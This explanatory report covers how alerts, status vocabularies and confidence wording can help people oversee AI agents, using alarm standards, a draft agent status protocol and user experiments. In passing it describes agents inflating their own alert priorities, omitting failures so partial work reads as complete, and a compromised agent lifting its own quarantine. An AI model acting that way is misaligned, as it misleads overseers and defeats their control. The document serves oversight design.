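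The document allows at most three priorities on a normal display, plus one for safety-critical alarms. About 80% of alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high. Only authorised staff, such as process engineers, should be able to change an alarm's priority. The same restriction makes sense for AI agents, since an agent that sets its own priorities could mark every request as urgent.

The limits on alarm rates during steady operation are as follows:

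| Average rate | Norwegian assessment | Share of the operator's time at 3 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable | Over 300% |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | 150% |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 60% |
| Less than one every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | Under 30% |

ISA-18.2 sets almost the same limits. About 150 alarms a day is very likely to be acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. The refund shop's original monitor, with 509 alerts in eight hours, falls in the worst category. The better monitor, with 59, produces one about every eight minutes, which is between "manageable" and "very likely to be acceptable". At 5%, about three of the 59 alerts would be high priority.

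The last column is a calculation for the refund shop, and it shows why the limits don't transfer directly to AI agents. A request to approve a long code change might take ten minutes to read properly, and then one every ten minutes would fill an operator's whole shift. A team that oversees agents should measure how long its operators need for each kind of alert before adopting a limit from a control room.

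The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate considers two to ten alarms a minute hard to cope with during a major upset. Above ten, operators will very likely stop using the alarm system, and Longford had 12 a minute. The Directorate also recommends recording how long operators take to accept alarms. Very short times are as much a warning sign as very long ones, because an operator who accepts an alarm within a second has probably not read it.

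### What the control-room rules rest on

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a source for each of its guidelines. The rule on specific titles comes from the first edition, published in 1981, two years after the Three Mile Island accident. Most of the rules on what a message should contain come from a 1994 report, which, according to the Commission's *Advanced Alarm Systems* (2000), drew on existing guidelines and standards, industry experience and research literature. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate cites EEMUA 191, a British guide, for its rules on responses, priorities and rates, so the agreement between the two is not independent support for those rules. The Directorate cites no source for its rule on the content of messages.

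The US commission did test alarm systems in a simulator. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000) describes an experiment in Halden, Norway, with six two-person crews from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The operators had about ten years of control-room experience on average. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system:

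- The display showed alarms as fixed tiles, as a message list beside a smaller set of tiles, or as a message list with the important alarms built into diagrams of the plant.
- Processing left all alarms in place, removed nuisance alarms (about half of the total), or removed redundant ones as well (about three-quarters in all).
- The less important alarms appeared on a separate list, or stayed hidden until an operator asked for them.

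The researchers combined these features into eight designs. Each crew completed 16 trials, with one simple and one complex fault for each design, for a total of 96 trials. The faults ranged from a turbine shutdown to a ruptured steam generator tube. The researchers scored the state of the plant and compared the operators' actions with an ideal response that experts had worked out in advance. They also paused each trial three times, blanked the screens and asked the operators what was happening in the plant.

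Every crew detected the faults and handled them effectively. The alarm design had no significant effect on the state of the plant and few effects on the other measures, most of which depended on how complex the fault was. The researchers explained that they had deliberately included only good designs, that the control room offered plenty of other information, and that operators changed how they looked for it to suit each design. With only six crews, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

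The operators' preferences were clearer. Eight of the twelve ranked the mixture of tiles and messages first. Ten preferred the strongest reduction in alarms, and all twelve ranked the unreduced version last. They valued the message list because it was detailed and showed the order of events, but stopped using it when too many alarms arrived. Some worried that the strongest reduction might remove something important, or that an alarm system could become too complex for operators to understand.

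The experiment provides very little evidence about wording. All the designs used the same message format, which gave the component, its identifier, the parameter or status, the consequence, the current value and the limit. Operators said the messages contained the information they needed, but they had no other wording to compare them with. The researchers also used the experiment to check 19 existing guidelines, none of which covered how to phrase a message.

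The rule to separate alarms from status messages came closest to being tested. Researchers combined removing status messages with two other techniques for reducing nuisance alarms, and the operators liked the result. The researchers never tried removing status messages alone, so its share of the benefit is unknown.

*Advanced Alarm Systems* used these results to revise the guidelines. It concluded that recent research had strengthened the guidelines most on processing alarms and on keeping hidden alarms available. It also stressed that operators need to know how reliable an alarm is and need a way to confirm it. A refund alert could provide both by including "about 1 in 7 alerts of this kind is correct" and a link to the order.

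### A proposed vocabulary for the state of an agent

Control-room rules assume that sensors report on equipment. An AI agent often reports on itself, and each agent framework has its own words for doing so. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, propose a common vocabulary. Version 0.1, dated October 2026, is a draft for discussion that no standards body has reviewed or endorsed. Agents send short messages about their state to a status server, which passes them on to dashboards and other software. The protocol divides an agent's state into five dimensions that can change independently:

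| Dimension | What it describes | Examples of state names |
|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle | Whether the agent is running and can take on work | idle, busy, at-capacity, paused, offline, unreachable, crashed |
| Health | Whether a fault or limit is hindering it | healthy, degraded, rate-limited, quota-exhausted, dependency-down, stalled |
| Task | How far a particular task has got | queued, working, input-required, awaiting-approval, completed, failed, timed-out |
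| Floor | Whether the agent has the turn to speak in a conversation among agents | requesting-floor, has-floor, yielded, floor-revoked |
| Governance | Whether a restriction applies to it | normal, sandboxed, quarantined, policy-violation, under-review |

An agent can be busy, degraded and awaiting approval for one of its tasks at the same time. Fixed names for these states give operators the consistent terms recommended in control-room guidance. They also remove one ambiguity from "Action required: review" by showing whether the task is waiting for a person ("awaiting-approval") or not ("working").

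Some of the names are still easy to misread. "Auth" has two meanings, because "auth-required" means that a task needs more authorisation and "auth-error" means that an agent's credentials have expired or are invalid. "Under-review" suggests that a person is looking into the matter, but the reviewer could be software acting on a person's behalf, which the protocol also counts as an operator. A dashboard for people should translate these names into plain descriptions, such as "suspended, no person has looked at this yet".

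### Missed heartbeats and stale data

A crashed agent can't report that it has crashed, so each agent sends a signal, called a heartbeat, at an interval it declares in advance, between 1 and 300 seconds. If the server receives nothing for two and a half intervals, it marks the agent "unreachable". An agent with a ten-second interval gets this label after 25 seconds. With the longest permitted interval, a dashboard could keep showing a crashed agent as "busy" for twelve and a half minutes, which is too long if the agent was about to pay out money.

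Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the server keep displaying the last known task but mark it as stale, since nobody can know whether it is still current. The refund shop's display could read "Agent 7 unreachable since 14:02. Last reported task: sending refunds. Current state unknown." Without the last sentence, an operator might assume that the agent had stopped sending refunds, when it may only have lost its connection to the status server.

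If the agent stays silent for a further period (the draft recommends 24 hours), the server may treat it as "offline" and discard its current state. But "offline" otherwise means that an agent has shut down cleanly, so an operator who returns after a weekend could mistake a crash for an orderly shutdown.

A heartbeat also can't show that an agent is making progress, because one part of a program can keep sending signals while another is stuck. The draft therefore includes an optional counter that goes up each time the agent completes a step, such as a call to a model or a tool. If the counter stops for too long while a task is under way, the server marks the agent "stalled". This catches an agent that has frozen but not one that repeats the same useless step, since every repetition raises the counter.

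### When outside observations override an agent

The protocol lets other components report on an agent, and records who reported what. The rules on whose report counts differ by dimension:

- For lifecycle, "unreachable" from the server and "crashed" from a supervising program override the agent's own report until the agent sends a new message.
- For health, a report from another agent doesn't replace the self-report. The server shows both, and dashboards should highlight any disagreement.
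- For governance, a restriction set by an operator or a guardrail (software that screens an agent's output) overrides the self-report. The agent can't lift it, and a guardrail can't lift one that an operator has set.

Self-reports need such checks even when no attacker has taken over the agent. An agent that could not open a file it needed may finish the rest of its task and leave the problem out of its report. The operator may then mistake a partial result for a complete one, because nothing in the report indicates the problem.

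The protocol's override rules would not catch this kind of error, because the agent is running, its heartbeats arrive on time and its step counter is rising. Gosmar and colleagues define "completed" as "Finished successfully", but their draft has no state for a result that someone has checked, and no rule that lets an outside observation correct a false "completed". A completed task can't change state, so it can't become "failed" if the bank refuses the payment an hour later. When the server takes its data from OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for monitoring software, it marks a task "completed" as soon as the agent's run ends without a reported error.

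A team could work around this by leaving the task as "working" until an independent check finishes, or by defining its own intermediate state, which the draft permits. Amounts and names would still have to come from another system, because the protocol bars user data from its messages. An operator could learn from a message that agent 7 is awaiting approval, but not that the approval is for a $480 refund on a $48 order.

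A guardrail that quarantines agents can also raise false alarms, and if attacks are rare, most of its quarantines may be needless. The override rule is still reasonable for restrictions, since a wrongly quarantined agent causes a delay, while a compromised agent that could release itself might do much more harm. Because the guardrail can be wrong, an alert should read "Guardrail suspects a planted instruction" rather than "Agent compromised".

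### What Article 14 of the AI Act asks of an interface

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, "including with appropriate human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a "stop" button or something similar. They should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

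The article prescribes no wording, but wording affects several of these abilities. An operator can't interpret "Refunds completed" correctly without knowing what "completed" covers. A "stop" button needs a message listing what has stopped, what is still running and what has already happened. The article probably doesn't cover the refund shop, because the Act doesn't list customer refunds as a high-risk use. The article would cover an agent that screens job applicants.

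The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively, at the latest. Developers can find the date that applies to them in the Act's current consolidated text, rather than in the original version or the proposal.

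### "Refunds completed", rewritten

The control-room rules and the gaps in the protocol both support splitting "Refunds completed" into what the agent requested, what the bank executed and what a monitor verified. The Three Mile Island light did not distinguish a command from its result. The version below is an illustration, and no study has measured whether operators read it more accurately than the original.

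| Stage | Status at 14:12 | Time of latest data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requested | Agent 7 requested 25 refunds | 14:02 | Agent 7's own report |
| Executed | 24 paid, 1 refused | 14:05 | Bank's payment record |
| Verified | 21 amounts match their orders, 3 not yet checked | 14:10 | Order monitor |

The last row says "amounts match their orders" because operators would be likely to read too much into "verified" alone. The monitor has compared the amounts but has not established that the customers were entitled to the money. The times show the operator that the bank's figures are seven minutes old. The sources help only if they are independent. If agent 7 had copied the bank's answer into its own report, the second row would still be a self-report and should be labeled as one.

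The table is much longer than two words, and twenty such tables would fill a screen. A dashboard could shorten each one to "25 requested, 24 paid, 21 matched" and show the full table on request. The table belongs on a status page because most of it needs no response. The refused payment does need a response, so it should have a separate alert: "Medium priority. Bank refused agent 7's $36 refund for order 5518 at 14:05: account closed. Ask the customer for new bank details by 17:00."

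The three unchecked refunds need no alert at first, but they should trigger one if the monitor has not finished checking them by a set time. Otherwise, a broken monitor would look the same as one that is still checking. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes similar reactor alarms that go off when an expected event does not happen, such as when control rods do not reach their final position in time.

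## Laboratory experiments on urgency words, alarm reliability and detail

Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of an alert, which accident investigations can't. But the participants are usually students or people paid to take part online, and a mistake costs them at most a small bonus.

### "Danger", "warning" and "caution"

Safety standards give each signal word its own meaning. The industrial equipment maker Atlas Copco lists the usual definitions on its page *Safety signal words*. "Danger" means that a hazard will kill or seriously injure someone who doesn't avoid it, and "warning" means that it could. "Caution" covers minor or moderate injuries, and "notice" covers matters unrelated to injury. Hellier, Wright and Edworthy (2000) note in *Investigating the perceived hazard of warning signal words* that guidelines often recommend "danger", "warning" and "caution" for decreasing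 levels of hazard.

Readers don't pick up all of these distinctions. For *Communicating Severity of Hazard with the Signal Word on a Safety Sign*, Jensen and McCammack (2004) had 59 college students rate how severe a hazard each of five words suggested. "Deadly" ranked first, "danger" second, and "notice" last. "Warning" and "caution" tied for third, although by the official definitions a "warning" hazard can kill and a "caution" hazard can't. The students rated "danger" as more severe than "warning", but the official difference between those words is how likely the injury is.

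If the refund shop used "Warning" for payments that the bank can't recall and "Caution" for payments that it can, operators would probably treat the two alike. The shop could choose words that differ more in urgency, such as "Danger" and "Notice", but it would do better to write "The bank can't recall this payment after 15:00", which operators can understand without knowing how the words rank.

Severity ratings also don't show what people will do. In the C-HIP model, they cover only comprehension, which comes several stages before behaviour. *Individual Differences in Behavioral Compliance to Warnings Representing Varying Degrees of Threat* (Weaver, Gerber and colleagues, 2003) examined whether two traits, sensation seeking and health orientation, influenced actual compliance with a health warning during a simulated chemistry demonstration. If such traits matter, two operators could give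 "danger" the same rating and still respond differently.

Ratings also don't reflect an operator's experience with a particular alarm. An operator who has seen "danger" on 500 harmless refunds may still rate the word as severe. Experiments with unreliable alarms show how such experience affects behaviour.

### Responding to alarms that are often false

In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (1995), Bliss, Gilson and Deaton interrupted 138 undergraduates with alarms during a demanding manual task. Depending on the condition, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so responded to all of the alarms or to none.

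Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who responds to a random 75% of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Responding to every alarm would be right 75% of the time. If 25% of alarms are true, the figures are the same, but the better strategy is to ignore every alarm. This comparison assumes that a missed danger is no worse than a needless response.

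Manzey and colleagues found less matching in the first of their four experiments, in which 56 students inspected containers in a simulated chemical plant while doing arithmetic. The students had no way to check an alarm. Of the 21 students whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all of them. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half of the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them and 3 responded to nearly all. The other 16 responded to some, and tended to respond to more alarms than were true, for instance to 66% when 50% were true. The researchers showed the students a table of the alarm's hits and errors and paid them for correct decisions, which may have encouraged all-or-nothing strategies.

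The second experiment let 80 students check each alarm against reliable data, which took about eight seconds and kept them from doing the arithmetic. With this option, almost nobody ignored alarms. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, students checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. When 70% were true, students trusted more of them without checking, so they made the right decision only 82% of the time. In a third experiment, lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference, and only 3 of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task in the fourth experiment did affect the result, so operators with more work may check less diligently.

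Checking also slowed the students' other work. In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were true, students who could check completed about 61 arithmetic orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Checking the refund shop's 509 daily alerts would take 68 minutes at eight seconds each, or about two hours at 14 seconds each. A shop could spare that time, but its alerts are true only 1.8% of the time, less than a fifth of the lowest share that Manzey and colleagues tested. Their students also worked for a single session rather than for months.

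People stopped ignoring alarms when they could check them quickly, even though the alarms were no more accurate. An alert that shows the refund beside the order, or links directly to both, gives the operator that kind of check. An operator who sees only the word "danger" has no quick way to check the alert, like the students in the first experiment.

### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared an aid that gave many false alarms with one that missed many failures. Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key whenever a failure occurred, meaning that the gauge's value left a safe range. This happened in half of the 80 test trials. Three of the four groups had an aid that announced failures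 in a synthetic voice. The researchers told the students in advance whether the aid was reliable and which kind of error it made.

| Aid | Failures announced | False alarms | Time to report a failure | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0.82 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 | 0.42 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 1.91 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 0.88 s | 2.61 |

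Students whose aid gave false alarms were slower and less accurate than students with no aid. Students whose aid missed four out of five failures were about as fast as those with no aid. When their aid announced a failure, they responded in 0.37 seconds, as quickly as students with the perfect aid. They had learned that an announcement was always correct but that a failure could easily occur without one.

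Students with the false-alarm-prone aid tracked the target worse than students with the perfect aid even before any announcement, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge. They could have ignored it until the voice spoke, because their aid never missed a failure. False alarms had therefore reduced reliance as well as compliance. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, an eye-tracking study by Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, supports this conclusion. According to Dixon and colleagues, frequent false alarms drew the pilots' eyes towards the raw readings and away from their other tasks.

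Evidence is mixed on whether false alarms reduce people's trust in a system's all-clear signal. Manzey and colleagues found that students kept trusting a green light that was usually right, however many false alarms the system gave, but the experiments were not designed to detect such an effect. They list Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, among the studies that did find one. One possible reason for the disagreement is that false alarms are easier to notice than misses. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people may come to see the whole system as error-prone, without distinguishing between false alarms and misses.

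The Dixon experiment doesn't show that misses are harmless for operators of AI agents. The researchers measured speed and accuracy, and a missed failure was no worse for a student than a false alarm. In the refund shop, a missed $480 refund costs money, while a false alarm takes three minutes. The students could also catch missed failures by watching the gauge, whereas an operator with twenty agents can't read everything they do. Each group had only about eight students. One group heard 72 announcements and another heard 8, so some of the harm from false alarms may have come from the interruptions rather than from the announcements being false.

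The experiment gives a reason to consider more than wasted checks when setting a monitor's threshold, because false alerts may also draw operators' attention to agents that are working properly.

### Alarms with more than two levels

A likelihood alarm has several levels that show how probable a dangerous event is, whereas an ordinary alarm is only on or off. In a 1988 experiment, people tracked a target while deciding whether four numbers on a display came from a "signal". A simulated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to show how likely a signal was. People used this information in their decisions, and the graded alerts could help them divide their attention between the two tasks. The extra levels did not necessarily demand more attention.

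Two levels would help the refund shop because its monitor already scores every refund, and a single alarm discards most of that information. The shop could call an alert "high" if it also passed the stricter threshold and "low" if it passed only the original one:

| Level | Alerts a day | True alerts | Share true | Loss above which a 3-minute check pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | about 56 | about 6 | 11% | $13 |
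| Low | about 452 | about 3 | 0.6% | $260 |

An operator who checks only the high alerts finds about two-thirds of the harmful refunds that the monitor flags, in about a ninth of the time it would take to check every alert. The share of low alerts that are harmful refunds is small but still almost six times the base rate, so the label "low" shouldn't suggest that a refund is safe.

With the same figures, grading alerts can't help if every refund is worth less than $13, because no alert justifies a three-minute check, or if every refund is worth more than $260, because the operator should check them all. The levels affect the decision only for sums in between. When a check takes 20 seconds, the two limits fall to about $1.50 and $29, so most ordinary refunds are worth checking at either level and the levels only help decide the order. Levels are also useless if nearly all alerts have the same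 one.

In *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information*, Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey ran two studies in which people did several tasks with graded alarms and could check each alarm. They examined how performance depended on the mix of alarm levels and on how hard each alarm was to check. A quick check and a graded alarm both reduce the operator's uncertainty, so adding one helps less when the operator already has the other.

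"Warning" and "caution" would be a bad pair of names for alert levels because the students rated them as equally severe. The share of alerts that are true, "about 1 in 9", would be a clearer label than "high", though it could become inaccurate if the monitor or the agents change.

### DroneWorld: leaving out what the operator already knows

The experiments so far varied the urgency or accuracy of alerts. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) tested whether an AI assistant can shorten its alerts by omitting what a person can infer. They recruited 114 people online and compared two voice assistants in DroneWorld, a simulated monitoring task.

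Each participant watched four drones on a grid of 24 changing numbers, six per drone, for battery, altitude, wind speed, rotor, distance and no-fly zone. In each scene, which lasted about 17 seconds, three or four numbers became critical and the participant had to click each one. No colour or flashing marked the critical numbers, so participants had to read the grid or listen to the assistant to find them. A briefing before each scene told participants about some of the coming problems, covering about 75% of them across the ten well-briefed scenes and about 30% across the ten poorly briefed scenes.

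The baseline assistant named each problem in full, such as "drone 3, battery low", in the order they arose. It had time for two such alerts in each scene, and sometimes a beep. The other assistant, the pragmatic planner, took account of the briefing. If the participant already expected that drone's battery to fail, it could say just "battery low" and use the time saved for another problem.

One well-briefed scene had four problems: drone 1's battery, drone 3's wind speed, drone 3's distance and drone 4's altitude. The briefing had covered all but the distance. The baseline announced drone 1's battery and drone 3's wind speed, then beeped. In the same time, the planner announced "battery", "drone 3, distance" and "altitude", so participants heard about the distance problem, which they had no reason to expect.

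### The mathematics of a shorter message

The planner is based on the Rational Speech Act framework, a model of how speakers choose words and how listeners interpret them. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) give the usual formula in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*. The probability that a speaker chooses message u to communicate situation s is:

S(u | s) ∝ exp(α × [log L(s | u) − C(u)])

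L(s | u) is the probability that a listener who hears u will think of s, and C(u) is the cost of the message, such as its length. The difference in square brackets is the message's utility. The parameter α sets how strictly the speaker prefers the message with the highest utility. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results must be scaled to add up to 1. Das and colleagues print the formula without the exponential. That version can rank messages but can't give probabilities, because the logarithm of a probability is never above zero.

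Suppose drone 3's battery is low, each word costs 0.1 and α is 5. These values are only for illustration:

| Listener's expectation | Utility of "battery low" | Utility of "drone 3, battery low" | Chance that the speaker chooses the short alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% sure it would be drone 3 | −0.31 | −0.40 | 62% |
| All four drones equally likely | −1.59 | −0.40 | 0.3% |

The short alert is slightly better for the first listener and almost useless to the second. A listener can also reason about the speaker's choice:

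L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s)

P(s) is what the listener believed beforehand. Scontras and colleagues give the example of a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A listener who hears "blue" should give the blue square a 60% chance, because someone who meant the circle could have said "circle". Listeners draw conclusions from words that a speaker could have used but didn't. If some refund alerts say "matched to order", an operator may take an alert without those words to mean that nobody has compared the refund with the order, but only if the operator knows that the longer version exists.

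The basic model chooses one message in a world that doesn't change. In *Planning Ahead with RSA*, Das, Duff and colleagues (2026) extended it to a sequence of alerts. If a is the attention that an alert draws to a number, the listener's belief in that number's true value becomes:

new belief = a + (1 − a) × old belief

If *a* is 0.8 and the old belief is 0.1, the new belief is 0.82. The planner adds up these beliefs for all the numbers that are critical at each moment, then sums the totals over the whole scene and uses this score to compare possible sequences of alerts. A long alert keeps the voice channel busy, so the planner also accounts for the delay to whatever comes next.

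### What the participants did

Participants with the planner detected 85.8% of critical problems, compared with 78.5% for the baseline. Their sensitivity was also higher and their criterion did not reliably differ, so they were not simply clicking more.

| Scenes | Planner | Baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly briefed | 86.0% | 74.5% | 11.5 points |
| Well briefed | 85.7% | 82.4% | 3.3 points, not statistically significant |

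The researchers had predicted the opposite pattern, with well-briefed people gaining most because they can fill in the most missing detail. The two kinds of briefing used different scenes, which may also explain some of the contrast.

People coped well with the shortened alerts. They resolved 95.3% of them by the end of the scene, compared with 97.9% of the planner's full alerts. After a short alert ended, they took 0.62 seconds longer to click correctly, presumably because they had to work out which drone the alert referred to. But short alerts took 1.15 seconds less to speak, so people still clicked correctly about half a second sooner, measured from the start of the alert.

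Participants rated the planner helpful in 92.9% of scenes and the baseline in 83.8%. They did not find the planner more demanding or frustrating. Opinions differed, and one participant complained that "only partly providing an answer slowed me down".

### Why the planner did better

The planner differed from the baseline in which problems it announced, when it announced them and how much detail it gave. Das and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show which of these differences mattered, but their list of the alerts in every scene provides a strong clue. The planner gave 21 shortened alerts, 15 of them in the well-briefed scenes, where its advantage was small. It gave none in seven of the ten poorly briefed scenes. Unless the other three scenes account for the whole gain, most of it must have come from choosing better problems to announce and better times to announce them.

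In one poorly briefed scene, both assistants gave two full alerts and a beep. The baseline announced drone 1's altitude and drone 2's battery, although the briefing had already mentioned the battery. The planner announced drone 2's distance and drone 4's wind speed, both new to the participant. Across all scenes, the planner announced 94.1% of the problems missing from the briefing, while the baseline announced 38.3%. The baseline also ran out of time before reaching any problems that arose late in a scene. Participants caught 47.3% of those problems with the baseline and 89.5% with the planner.

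A third assistant would have separated these explanations by naming every problem in full, like the baseline, but starting with the ones missing from the briefing. If it did as well as the planner, designers could get the benefit without asking anyone to guess a missing name. In the refund shop, alerts about cases that the operator has not yet opened would come before alerts about cases already on the screen.

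The 95.3% figure also needs care because Das and colleagues counted an alert as resolved when the participant clicked any one of the critical numbers it could refer to. If two batteries were low, for example, clicking either one resolved the alert "battery low". When a short alert fitted two critical numbers, participants caught both 70% of the time. That is a good result for a two-word message, but at that rate an operator who had to stop two agents would miss one of them in three cases out of ten.

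Participants could also resolve many short alerts without remembering the briefing. "Battery low" narrows the search from 24 numbers to four, and anyone can see which of the four is low. Memory did play some part. Among the numbers an alert could refer to, participants were more likely to click first on one they had expected to become critical, even after the researchers controlled for the values on the screen.

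The planner did not improve recall. When participants reported after each scene which numbers had become critical, the two groups were about equally accurate. One participant wrote that "each one was forgotten as the next came up." Forgetting may be acceptable for an operator who only has to stop a payment in time, but it is a problem for one who has to brief the next shift or explain to a customer what happened.

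Participants did not have to be trained operators, and a wrong click had no consequences. The researchers also encouraged cooperation by telling participants that the assistant had received the same briefing as they had. However, Das and colleagues cite an experiment by Mayn, Loy and Demberg in which people were less willing to look for an implied meaning in an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than a person.

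### When an alert has to name the agent

In the refund shop, the equivalent of "battery low" would be "refund is ten times the order total", with no agent or order number. This could work if the alert appeared on agent 7's page just after the operator opened it, because the page would name the agent. It would be unsafe on a screen shared by twenty agents. If agents 7 and 12 were both about to send large refunds, the operator might stop agent 12 while agent 7's payment went through.

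The DroneWorld planner also had information about what each participant had read, because the researchers had written the briefings. Participants still remembered the briefing in only 88% to 94% of trials. A real system would have to infer what an operator knows from clicks or open pages, and Das and colleagues say that such inferences will sometimes be wrong. An operator just back from lunch may see the same screen as before but no longer know what the agents are doing.

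Omitting the agent's name also saves much less in writing than in speech. In DroneWorld, a full alert took about 2.8 seconds to say, and nothing else could play during that time. On a screen, "Agent 7" can sit in a fixed column where an operator can find it at a glance or skip it. Keeping the name in the log also helps anyone who reads the alert later, without the original context. Written alerts should therefore keep the agent's name, the order number and the amount, and save space by dropping explanations the operator has already read. A spoken alert might omit the name when it could refer to only one agent and a wrong guess would be easy to undo, but a request to stop or approve a payment should always include it.

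## Experiments on how an AI system's confidence is worded

An alert may also include a confidence statement, such as "probably a refund request" or "92% confident". Operators can use it to decide which outputs to check if they interpret it as the designer intended. Researchers studied how people interpret such statements long before AI agents existed, and much of that work used wording from climate reports.

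### How people read "likely" and "very likely"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its probability words official definitions. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested whether readers interpret those words as defined. They showed 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report and asked what probability each sentence was meant to convey. Some participants saw only the words, some could also open a table of the official meanings, and others saw a number range beside each word.

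| Term | Official meaning | Median reading, no range in the sentence | Median reading, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

Individual answers varied widely around the medians. A quarter of participants took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Age, sex and attitudes to climate change did not explain the differences. The separate table of meanings helped little, even though participants could open it at any time. Putting ranges inside the sentences worked better, cutting the share of estimates outside the official meaning from 53% to 41%.

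Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, summarised a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In every sample, people read the panel's uncertainty terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended. Adding the numerical range to each term raised the share of people who understood the terms correctly from 27% to 40%, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma on the news site SciDev.Net, so most people still misread them. Budescu attributes part of the misreading to the official meanings, which are more extreme than everyday usage. Boundaries based on how people use the words matched readers' estimates about 40% of the time, compared with 26% for the panel's own.

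Context also changes how people interpret a probability word. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which "possible" stood for probabilities from 17% to 89%, and people read it as more probable when it referred to deafness than to insomnia. An operator may read "possible fraud" as more probable than "possible typing error", even if the agent uses "possible" for the same probability in both alerts.

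Numbers avoid some of this ambiguity but can seem too precise. Ulmer and colleagues explain that people treat multiples of five as approximations and other numbers as exact. An operator could therefore mistake an agent's guess of "92%" for a measurement.

Unlike these readers, operators of AI agents see the same terms every day and may learn what they mean in practice, but only if they find out which outputs were right. Until then, an organization whose agents write "likely" should print the probability range beside the word each time, because few operators will look up a definition.

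### "I'm not sure, but..."

Chatbots more often express uncertainty in phrases than in official terms. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an AI system's answer after different openings:

| Opening | Share of people who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

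The 16-point gap between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" is surprising, but it may be partly due to chance. Every figure in the results is a multiple of 4%, which suggests only about 25 answers per phrase. The gap between "not sure" and "certain" is far too large to be explained by chance.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) named their influential early experiment on such hedges after the phrase "I'm not sure, but...". According to Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, that phrase made people rely less on the AI system when it was wrong, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) describe the same experiment less favourably in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, saying that hedging lowered people's confidence and acceptance without making them more accurate.

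The disagreement matters because a hedge that makes people reject more wrong answers may also make them reject more right ones. Later researchers studied where the uncertainty appears and whether it appears on the outputs that warrant it. They also measured changes in belief that a count of accepted answers would not show.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 304 people rated how strongly they believed a claim before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone were associated with the largest changes in belief. Highly confident responses also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but led fewer of them to switch sides. A mild hedge can therefore make a message more persuasive, so designers can't assume it will make operators more careful.

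### Lower trust without better judgement

A confidence statement can raise or lower an operator's trust in all outputs, help the operator tell right outputs from wrong ones, or prompt the operator to check an output. Designers often hope for all three effects, but an experiment that measures only trust can't show whether the other two occurred.

Suppose an operator reviews 100 refunds, of which 10 are wrong. Without any confidence statement, the operator stops half of the wrong refunds and a tenth of the right ones. The shop then adds "I'm not sure, but..." to every refund, which makes the operator more suspicious of all of them. The figures are invented:

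| Confidence statement | Wrong refunds stopped | Right refunds stopped | Correct decisions | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 86 | 1.28 |
| "I'm not sure" on every refund | 9 of 10 | 45 of 90 | 54 | 1.28 |
| "I'm not sure" mostly on wrong refunds | 9 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 90 | 2.56 |

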